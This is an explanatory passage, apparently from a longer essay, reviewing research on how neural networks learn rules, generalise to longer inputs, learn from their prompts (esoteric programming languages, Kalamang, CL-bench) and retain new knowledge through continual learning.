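The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between c's angle and 90°. The score is 1 for c = 3 and 0.87 for its neighbours, 2 and 4, so the gap is small. A second circle, on which each hour is 150°, widens it. On that circle 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87, so adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five such circles.

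To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies that correspond to the circles, and accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, performance improved slightly. The rule had formed gradually, before the jump in accuracy. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built up the circles alongside the memorised answers. The test score rose sharply only after a penalty on large weights had gradually removed the memorised part. Without a penalty or something similar, the jump did not happen.

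Networks can adapt this method to other problems. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer that learns to multiply on such a circle converts the problem into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Training can also produce other solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

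The addition network learned a rule from 30% of the pairs, but the other pairs were still inside Marcus's training space, because each number had appeared as the first term about 34 times in training. If Nanda and colleagues had left out every pair containing 57, the network would have had no examples to learn where 57 belongs on the circles. A person could work out where 57 belongs if told that the numbers run in order.

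### When a network learns the rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers with about 90 million weights to study which training data lead a network to learn a rule. Each problem gives a three-token example, then two tokens that the network must complete following the same pattern. After "fox pen fox", the correct completion of "cup hat" is "cup" (the ABA rule). After "fox pen pen", it is "hat" (the ABB rule). The words here stand in for the arbitrary tokens used in the study.

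Li and Webb intervened in the network's internal activity, because a high score would not show how it solved the task. They averaged the activity at the third token over many ABA examples, and did the same for many ABB examples. Then, on a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average from the activity and added the ABB average, leaving the tokens unchanged. If the network stores the rule separately from the words, its answer should switch from "cup" to "hat". They defined the flip rate as the share of problems in which the answer switched this way, and measured it when a network first reached 95% accuracy.

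| Number of different tokens | Rules in the training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The networks with 50 or 100 tokens also solved new problems, but by some method based on the statistics of particular tokens. With much longer training, they switched to the rule, as the addition network had. A far smaller transformer, with half a million weights, took longer to solve the 50-token task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

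They also varied how strongly a token predicted its role. In the extreme version, half the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B during training, and they then swapped the two groups for the test. With 100 tokens and two rules, the networks still did well on problems like those in training but failed on the swapped problems, because the associations they had learned now led to wrong answers. With a large vocabulary, the networks also solved the swapped problems.

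The swap is close to Marcus's test with odd numbers, since it puts a token in a place where it never appeared in training. Li and Webb repeated it with a plain feedforward network, the general type Marcus had used, which has no attention heads. With 10,000 tokens, this network also solved the swapped problems perfectly, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. This result counts against the view that a network needs built-in machinery for variables.

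Li and Webb's network differs from the one Marcus tested in how it represents its input. It converts a token into the same list of 64 numbers wherever the token appears, then adds a signal for its position. A token in an unfamiliar place therefore still shares features with its earlier appearances, and each of those numbers has varied during training. Marcus gave every digit a separate unit, so the digits had no features in common. Li and Webb's result fits the reply to Marcus that varied training can teach a network to generalize once its internal code provides overlap.

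Li and Webb's tasks were tiny, and their networks developed only part of the circuit that Yukang Yang and colleagues had found in large language models. Li and Webb's results support the claim that varied training data make networks more likely to learn rules, but they cannot establish how often a large model uses a rule when token statistics would also work.

### Longer inputs

A network that can combine known parts in new ways may still fail when it has to combine more of them than it did in training. The networks in the first SCAN study scored at most 20.8% on longer action sequences. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, it still got only 60.2% of the sequences right, so stopping too early was not the only problem. The 2023 network, which nearly solved the "jump" test, failed on every longer command.

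This need not conflict with the network's 77.8% on longer answers in the invented language. Those answers were longer only than the ones in the 14 examples, and the network had practised on answers of up to eight circles in its training episodes.

Changes in design or training can greatly reduce networks' failures on longer inputs, at least for addition. Sean McLeish and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, gave each digit a signal that marks its place within its number. Networks trained on sums of up to 20 digits then reached as much as 99% accuracy with 100 digits. Nayoung Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, kept the standard design and trained a network repeatedly on its own answers to slightly longer problems. It progressed from 10-digit to 100-digit addition.

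People are also less accurate when answers are longer. Lake and Baroni's participants got 80.7% right overall but 72.5% on the longer answers, even though they could see all the examples. Someone who can add two-digit numbers on paper can in principle add hundred-digit numbers the same way, but a mistake becomes more likely with every column.

### Two facts that never met

Suppose a network has learned that Ada's teacher is Ben and that Ben's home town is Oslo. To name the home town of Ada's teacher, it has to find Ben first and then find his home town. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on many invented facts like these. The training data also included two-step questions, but only about some of the facts.

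After very long training, the networks could answer new two-step questions if both facts had already appeared in other two-step questions. They failed if the facts had only appeared alone, even though they could recall each one.

Wang and colleagues traced this failure to where the networks store facts. A transformer processes its input in a fixed sequence of layers. The earlier layers identify Ben, so the later ones need the fact about his home town. Training stored a copy of a fact in the later layers only if some two-step question had required it. When the researchers made the layers share their weights, so that both steps could use the same stored copy, the networks did better on facts that had only appeared alone. Comparing two people's ages did not cause this problem, because a network can look up both ages in the same layers.

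Large language models show a related weakness. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans (2025) further trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two of the new facts when they had to answer immediately. They sometimes could when they already knew one of the two facts from their original training, so they had some ability to combine facts this way. The task is easier when a model may write down the intermediate answer, because that answer becomes part of its input and the model can use its earlier layers again to look up the second fact.

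Psychologists give people a similar task, called associative inference. A participant might learn that a boot goes with a kettle and, separately, that the kettle goes with a fern, and then have to choose which of several plants goes with the boot. In experiments by Dagmar Zeithamova, Alison Preston and others, people score well above chance, but lower than on the pairs they studied. So people can combine facts they have never used together, but not reliably. Gick and Holyoak's students also often missed a useful connection until someone hinted at it. Participants have the advantage that they usually get a few seconds to bring the kettle to mind before answering, which makes their situation closer to that of a model that writes down its intermediate step than to that of one that must answer at once.

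## What a frozen model can learn from its prompt

The networks that had to combine facts about Ada and Ben had all of those facts in their training data. A prompt can also contain facts and tasks that were in no training example, and a frozen model can often use them immediately. Researchers use the term in-context learning for doing a new task from information in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. It is the clearest exception to the claim that a network can use only its training data.

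Suppose a user tells a current chatbot that a florp is a spoon with holes, that Sanne has two in a drawer, and that she is poaching eggs, then asks what she could use to lift the eggs out. The chatbot will suggest one of her florps. The prompt supplied the word, its meaning and the contents of the drawer, while the weights supplied the English plural, the fact that poached eggs cook in water, and the reason holes help. The model needed both, because no amount of earlier training could have supplied the contents of Sanne's drawer, and an untrained network could do nothing with the prompt.

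A prompt can also convey a task through examples. Given "lamp, pmal", "river, revir" and then "stone", a model can answer "enots" without being told the rule. It is less clear whether the model has learned anything from the examples. Spelling words backwards is an old game, so the model may have learned it in training and used the examples only to identify the task. Much of the dispute about in-context learning is over how often this is the case.

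In both cases, whatever the model learns exists only in the activity that the prompt triggers in the network, including activity in its induction heads.

### A model from before the computer

To distinguish learning from recall, researchers need a task that the training data cannot contain. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. None of this text should mention a digital computer, so if the model, talkie, can write a program, it must have learned the programming language from the prompt.

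Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short problems in the programming language Python. Each problem gives the first line of a function and an English description of what it should do. The researchers put some randomly chosen Python functions into the prompt as examples and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. This is generous scoring. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

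1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

which is already 63% for p = 1%. They tested a series of models trained on the old text, each paired with a model of the same design trained on the modern web.

The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts, which were trained on plenty of code. The old-text models' scores rose slowly but steadily with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

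In Talkie's most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The function turns x into c, because x is letter 23 if a is 0, and 23 + 5 = 28, which wraps round to 2. Talkie had to write the function that decodes the message. It copied the encoding line and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus, which turns c back into x.

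Levine and colleagues say that this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that tended to copy examples with small plausible changes would also sometimes swap the right sign, and they do not report how many of the 100 attempts succeeded. Talkie could also have learned the idea in training, since ciphers like this are ancient and any old arithmetic book explains that subtraction undoes addition. In that case, the prompt had to supply only the notation. Still, a model with a 1930 cutoff wrote working lines in a language that appeared about sixty years later. This is a small piece of evidence against Felin's claim that models trained only on old text cannot reason forward about new problems.

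The gap between the old and new models is harder to interpret. Levine and colleagues also compared talkie with a modern twin on standard tests that do not involve programming. Talkie did worse on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap in knowledge scores. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Part of the remaining difference may come from poor scans. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books did only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised that to 70%. A cleaner collection of texts on the same subjects might therefore produce a model that programs better.

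Some later facts leaked into the training data, so Levine and colleagues go too far in describing such models as free of contamination by construction. Old books can have modern introductions, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. An earlier version with 7 billion weights had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The leaks seem patchy. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Some stray Python could have got past the filter too, although the simplicity of the correct answers suggests that talkie was trained on very little of it.

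The talkie-lm page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists the base model, the chat version and the modern twin, all with 13 billion weights. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text. The slow rise with scale makes a larger model worth testing. If it wrote longer programs of its own, they would be much harder to explain as copying with small changes.

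### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested leading models with ordinary training on tasks that their training data were unlikely to cover well. The models were given 80 programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, to solve in five languages that programmers invented largely as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a tape of numbers and change them. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play, and Unlambda builds everything out of a few basic functions. The code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

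The prompt always included the language's documentation. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript but at most 11.2% in any of the rare languages, all from the easiest of four difficulty levels. Adding three example programs to the prompt raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A conference abstract for *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that in-context learning mainly activates what a model already learned in training.

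Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models the same problems in four of the languages. This time the models could edit files, run their code any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-5.4 solved under each condition.

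| | Documentation only | With three example programs | With error reports, up to five tries | With files and unlimited test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 100 |

The weights were frozen in every column. The large rise in the last column came from what GPT-5.4 received and did while working on the problems, so the low scores in the first three columns do not show the limit of what such a model can learn without retraining.

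GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Even when Sharma and colleagues forbade this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Opus solved 27, about a third each. With documentation alone, GPT-5.4 solved only 2.5%.

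This partly supports the view that models rely on what they learned in training, because the best strategy was to turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. But the models still had to learn Brainfuck's rules well enough to write a correct generator, and a human programmer would probably take the same shortcut. The comparison with Python also mixes rarity with difficulty, because the designers of these languages made them awkward on purpose. A good Python programmer with only the manual would struggle too. Examples can help more when a rare language resembles a common one. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

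Sharma and colleagues also tried passing the method on to weaker models. Written advice to build and test a generator made little difference. A small library of Python code for building generators, with no solved problems in it, had a large effect on some of the models.

| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
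| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the tools but could not make them from a description, and Haiku could do neither. How much a model can learn from its input therefore depends heavily on its weights, even when the input contains nearly everything it needs.

Sharma and colleagues could not inspect the training data of these commercial models, and they do not claim that the languages were new to the models. Researchers have to look beyond programming languages to find a language that is almost absent from the written record.

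### Kalamang from one book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written texts, but a linguist has described it in a grammar of about 500 pages. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested a model by giving it material from this book and asking it to translate between Kalamang and English.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) gives the early results for translation into Kalamang. They are measured in chrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shares with a reference translation. The first models scored 45.8. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar at once, scored 59.1, which Google reported as better than a human.

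The human was not a fluent speaker and had learned from the same materials. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that this person might also have learned from examples during the test, and that each direction had only 50 short, easy sentences. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) adds that scoring translations by matching letters against a reference is a poor substitute for the judgement of native speakers, which is hard to obtain for such a language. It is therefore doubtful that a model learned Kalamang better than a person, but its very low score without the book shows that it did learn something.

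Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book helped. They separated its example sentences and word lists, which came with English translations, from its grammar explanations, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model in the same family. The scores below use chrF++, a version of the measure that also accounts for word order.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
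|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word lists only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The book's examples made up less than a fifth of its text but provided nearly all of the benefit. Adding the explanations did not improve translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, using the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than using the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues could predict scores well from the share of test words that occurred in the prompt. The explanations seem to have helped because they also mention Kalamang words. When they laid out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each sentence, the gap shrank to 0.7 points.

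They also trained a small translation model on the example sentences, without the explanations. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost identical to Gemini's score with the whole book in its prompt. For this task, it made little difference whether the model got the data through its prompt or through training.

Other languages showed a similar pattern. In most tests on Nepali and Guarani, examples worked at least as well as the complete grammar, and *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that excerpts from grammar books improved Manchu translation only slightly. Gemini could make some use of grammatical information when the task required it. Adding a description of Kalamang's grammatical features to the book's examples made it slightly better at telling real sentences from copies with the words reordered.

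Aycock and colleagues tentatively suggest that models differ from people, who tend to learn better when someone explains the examples. The participants who learned Nam and McClelland's Sudoku technique fit this idea. But nobody gave human learners the two halves of the Kalamang book separately. The model also dates from 2024, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether current models can apply a rule that they have only read.

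### Following a manual nobody has read before

CL-bench tests this on a much larger scale. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 sets of documents containing information very unlikely to be in models' training data, along with 1,899 tasks based on them. Some experts invented the contents, such as the laws and court decisions of a fictional country. Others altered real facts or definitions, so that a model had to follow the document even where it contradicted the model's training. The rest used obscure or very recent material. Writing a set and its tasks took an average of 20 hours.

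The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. The models did worst on tasks that required working out a pattern from data or reasoning inside a simulated environment, averaging 11.8%. In a task about delivery drones, the user asked Gemini 3 Pro to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. The model rightly refused, but its alternative omitted a legally required airspace request described in the manual and did not specify which drone to send.

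Dou and colleagues describe context learning as remarkably poor in current models. The scoring makes the figures look worse than they might. A task has 16.6 separate requirements on average, and a model that misses one gets nothing. If a model met each requirement independently with probability 0.92, it would solve about

0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25

or a quarter of the tasks. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true share of requirements that the models met was probably lower than 92%, but it could still be far higher than 23.7%. Format errors occurred in about a third or more of the failed answers. Dou and colleagues also say that people have this ability naturally, yet their table of results has no human score. A person who had to meet every requirement in a long unfamiliar manual would miss some as well.

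These results come from models released up to the end of 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, below its predecessor, so newer models are not always better at this. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods for helping models with the documents gave only limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt. On *CLBench-V*, a related test with images, the best of six recent models scored 0.28 out of 1.

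### New tasks or a choice among old ones

Models can evidently learn new facts from a prompt, but whether they can also learn a new kind of task from it seems to depend on how varied their training was. Allan Raventós and colleagues showed this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). They trained small transformers on prompts containing input-output pairs connected by a hidden linear rule. The network had to predict the output for another input. Each rule counted as a separate task.

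A simpler case shows the two ways to do this. Let the rule be y = wx, with a little noise, and suppose training used only w = 1 and w = 3. A new prompt gives the pairs (1, 2.4) and (2, 4.8), which come from w = 2.4. A learner that selects among old tasks compares their squared errors:

for w = 1: (2.4 − 1)² + (4.8 − 2)² = 9.8

for w = 3: (2.4 − 3)² + (4.8 − 6)² = 1.8

It settles on w = 3 and predicts 30 for x = 10, where the right answer is 24. More examples only make it surer of 30. A learner with a general method can estimate w from the pairs themselves, for instance by ridge regression, which pulls the estimate slightly towards zero to guard against noise:

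w ≈ Σxy / (Σx² + λ) = (2.4 + 9.6) / (1 + 4 + 0.25) ≈ 2.29

Here λ is 0.25, and the prediction for x = 10 is about 22.9. With more examples it approaches 24.

Networks trained on few rules behaved like the first learner and failed on new rules. Networks trained on more than roughly 16,000 different rules behaved like the second and handled new rules nearly as well as ridge regression does. Selecting among the old rules was still the better strategy for the training data, because every training prompt came from one of them. The networks generalised because training either did not produce that strategy or did not preserve it.

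Later studies have shown that the number of tasks is only part of the explanation. Liam Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that networks with a medium number of training tasks first learned the general method, then switched to selection with longer training. Chase Goddard and colleagues (2025) varied how widely the training rules were spread. When the spread was narrow, networks could handle only rules like those in training, but above a certain width they could handle linear rules of every kind. But Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) found that transformers trained on several families of functions were good at choosing the right family for a prompt and did badly on functions outside all of them.

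So the networks of Raventós and colleagues learned rules that were new to them, but only linear rules. Lake and Baroni's invented languages were also new to their network, but had the same general form as the 100,000 it had practised on. Nobody can count the tasks in a large language model's training text in this way, and a threshold found in small networks supports no definite conclusion about Kalamang or Brainfuck.

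*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test with real languages. The researchers further trained two copies of a model with 4 billion weights on eleven languages and varieties, with dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages in every prompt. One copy learned to reproduce the reference translations. The other generated its own translations and received a higher reward the closer they came to the reference. The researchers then froze both copies and tested them with the same kinds of help in the prompt. The table gives chrF scores out of 100.

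| | Before this training | Reproducing references | Reward for own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varieties of Romansh used in this training | 34.1 | 60.2 | 51.6 |
| Varieties of Romansh left out | 32.0 | 54.6 | 47.9 |
| Kalamang | 25.6 | 28.6 | 34.6 |
| Average of Kalamang and four other languages left out | 18.3 | 9.2 | 26.8 |

The first copy did best on Romansh, a small group of related dialects in Switzerland, but on distant languages it did worse on average than before this training. It had apparently learned the training languages themselves. The second copy had learned more about using a dictionary and examples, which carried over to languages unrelated to those in this training. The same training texts therefore led to different abilities, depending on what the model had to do with them.

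An average score of 26.8 still means poor translations, and the reward used the same letter-matching measure as the test. The four other languages were new only to this stage of training. One of them, Guarani, has millions of speakers, and Aycock and colleagues treat it as a language that models have already seen. Kalamang provides the clearest evidence, and the reward raised its score by 9 points.

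### When the prompt is gone

Dou and colleagues also ran their tasks without the documents. The share solved fell below 1%, so the tasks depend almost entirely on what the prompt contains. A model that has just spent an hour on the fictional country's laws no longer knows them when it starts a new conversation without the documents.

A person who had worked through the same cases would forget many details but could probably still recognise the country's main legal principles a week later. If software puts the documents back into the next prompt, the model must reread them all, and the share of tasks solved on CL-bench fell as the input grew longer.

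## What happens to learning after training ends

Suppose a colleague mentions over lunch that she is allergic to walnuts, and a week later someone who was at the table bakes her a cake without them. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages by which the brain keeps a fact like this. In the first, which starts soon after the lunch while that person is still awake, the brain stabilises the fragile new memory. In the second, the hippocampus replays the memory, which helps move it into the cortex.

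If a user mentions a walnut allergy and then asks for a cake recipe in the same conversation, a frozen model can leave out the walnuts. It has no way to remember the allergy after the conversation ends, whereas a person may remember it or forget it.

### The comparison with amnesia

Behrouz and colleagues compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. The end of training corresponds to the injury. The comparison is a good description of what happens to the walnut allergy, but it is less helpful for understanding what the model can do during the conversation or what amnesic people can still learn.

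A person with severe amnesia usually forgets a new fact within minutes, once they are distracted. Some models can take in a million tokens, about 750,000 words, and quote from them, although they use some parts of the text less reliably than others.

People with amnesia still learn in ways that a frozen model cannot. Brenda Milner reported in 1962 that H.M. got better over three days at tracing a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, though he did not remember having tried it before. Some patients even learn facts. Peter Bayley and Larry Squire (2002) taught three-word sentences to E.P., who had profound amnesia, in 24 sessions over twelve weeks. He slowly got better at supplying the last word, but failed when they replaced the second word with a synonym. So his brain could still change its connections without a working hippocampus, but what it learned was rigid.

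The blog post *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* instead compared a model's weights to DNA and a conversation to a lifetime. On this view, a model "knows" about Lincoln only in the way a child knows to pull its hand off a hot stove. A commenter replied that people acquire nearly all their knowledge during their lives, because the genome is too small to hold it, whereas a model's weights hold far more than any conversation. The blogger then withdrew most of the argument. The weights seem closer to a lifetime's knowledge than to a genome, which favours the amnesia comparison.

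### How new training overwrites old

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on whatever comes up. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new badly damages what the network could do before. A network with two weights is enough to show it. Let it predict the price of a coffee as

price = w × coffee + v × airport

where "coffee" is 1 for any coffee, and "airport" is 1 at the airport and 0 in town. A coffee costs 2 euros in town and 6 at the airport. Both weights start at 0, and the network trains first on town prices and then only on airport prices.

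| | w | v | Predicted price in town | Predicted price at the airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training in town | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After further training at the airport | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Weights that fit both | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

At the start of the second stage, the network predicts 2 euros for an airport coffee, which is 4 euros too low. Changing either weight affects that prediction equally, so gradient descent raises each by 2. This moves the shared weight w from 2, the value learned from the town prices, to 4. Some weights would fit both places, but nothing in the second stage indicates that w was already right, so the network now gets the town price wrong.

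Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, sort the standard remedies into four families, and each of them solves the coffee problem. Replay mixes some old town prices into the new training. Gradient-based methods remove from each update the part that would alter old answers, so that only v moves. Architecture-based methods reserve w for the old task and give the new one weights of its own. Regularisation adds a penalty for moving weights that matter to old tasks. With a penalty of strength λ, the network minimises

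(w + v − 6)² + λ(w − 2)²

which is zero only at w = 2 and v = 4. Elastic weight consolidation is a well-known method of this last kind.

All four work here because v was free to change to make up the difference. In a large network, most weights serve many purposes, so there may be no such spare weight. Behrouz and colleagues regard forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to make room for new information.

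How much a model forgets depends on how it is trained. Hou and colleagues cite a study by Luo and others in which models with 1 to 7 billion weights lost knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as developers trained them on successive sets of instructions. The larger models in that range lost more. But Zheng and others found that some of this loss was superficial, because the models still had the knowledge and had only stopped applying it to the old task. Ibrahim and others continued training models with up to 10 billion weights on new text. They kept the losses close to negligible by adjusting the size of the training steps and replaying a small amount of old text. A developer who still has the original data can therefore update a model with little forgetting, but doing this separately and frequently for every user is much harder.

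Some newer methods limit forgetting without using old data by keeping the model's outputs close to what it would already produce. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, is given a worked demonstration in its prompt. The other, the student, attempts the task without the demonstration, and training moves its answers towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on text it generates itself, its weights need not change much. Shenfeld and colleagues report that a single model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones, and learned new tasks better than a model trained directly on the demonstrations.

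*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found something similar for programming. A model that learned from its own attempts learned the new task better and kept more of its other abilities than one trained on fixed answers from the same teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) is more cautious, describing nearly seamless continual learning as a claim made for these methods and discussing ways in which self-distillation fails. Learning a few skills in a row is also a short test compared with the years over which people accumulate theirs.

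### Models that write their own training examples

Apart from forgetting, a second problem is that training on a text once stores very little of it in the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) showed this with short encyclopedia passages and a model of 7 billion weights. The model could understand the passages when they were in its prompt. Without them in the prompt, it answered 32.7% of the questions about them correctly, and training on the text of a passage raised this only to 33.5%.

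Their system, SEAL, has the model rewrite the material first, much as a student makes notes before an exam:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. A short round of training on the passage and the list adjusts a small set of added weights.
3. The updated model answers questions without seeing the passage.
4. The list that led to the best answers becomes an example from which the model learns to write better lists.

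Two rounds of this, with 50 passages in each, were enough to produce the results in the last row.

| Correct answers without the passage | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

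The improvement comes from stating the same information in several phrasings, which gives the model more than one way to learn it. The model still missed more than half of the questions about a passage it had just studied. The method is also slow, because trying out each list means training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. SEAL has no protection against forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues applied successive updates, scores on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse.

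A later system from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Synapse, uses a second language model to write the training material. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, typhoons and a World Cup that Brazil wins. Synapse turned them into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers. After training on this material, Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of the test questions correctly, compared with 63.32% using one of the best other methods. Gemma 3 answered 79.07% correctly, compared with 53.73%. The updated models were sometimes unreliable about exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and searching an outside database worked better for those. The researchers have not yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

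Test-time training also changes the weights while the model is in use, but usually only for the current task. Zweiger and colleagues tried it on ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must complete a new pair. Their program rotated and flipped the grids to make extra examples, trained the model on them briefly, and then had it solve the puzzle. A model with 1 billion weights solved none of the test puzzles from the prompt alone. When it chose its own training settings, 20% of its attempts succeeded, and after SEAL had taught it to choose them, 72.5% did. Settings designed by people reached 100%, but Zweiger and colleagues had picked only puzzles that the model could solve with such settings. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each.

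Each puzzle requires a small training run, and the model keeps nothing from one puzzle to the next unless someone saves the changed weights. Hou and colleagues count such methods as continual learning only when the changes last and affect later behaviour.

Researchers have also tried letting a model change its weights without any training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, who gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights, graded answers to practice problems and a workspace for running code. The model's best edit raised its score on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight sessions reported for that version of the experiment, the model withdrew its edit. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found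 no independent replication. The experiment tested improvement in a skill, so it does not show whether a model could record a new fact this way.

### Parts that update at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues attribute the problem to the transformer's design. When a transformer is in use, the activity in its attention layers changes with every token, while the weights of its other layers never change. The brain works at many speeds in between, so they designed a system, called Hope, with a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. Blocks that update often soon lose what they took in, while those that update rarely hold it for longer. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still have it and can partly restore it.

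To test the idea, the researchers rebuilt two Llama models along these lines and trained them further on 15 billion tokens. In one task, models learned Kalamang and Manchu from material in the prompt, one language after the other, and then translated from both into English. An ordinary model did far worse after learning the languages in sequence than after learning each one separately. The version of Hope with three additional levels of memory learned them in sequence and almost matched the ordinary model's scores from learning them separately.

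But compression loses exact details. In another experiment, Behrouz and colleagues trained models from scratch and hid a long random identifier in a text of 16,000 tokens. A standard transformer, which can look back at every token, found it 40.8% of the time, and Hope found it 24.8%. When several similar items were hidden in the text, the transformer scored 61.4% and Hope 14.8%. A version of Hope that kept standard attention did about as well as the transformer on both tests. The slower memories are therefore more promising as an addition to the exact record of the prompt than as a replacement for it. They also need more memory, and the more often they update, the more computing they need. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved catastrophic forgetting in general.

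### Knowing a fact in one direction

Even if all of this worked and a new fact stayed in the weights permanently, the model might be able to use it only for the purpose it was trained for.

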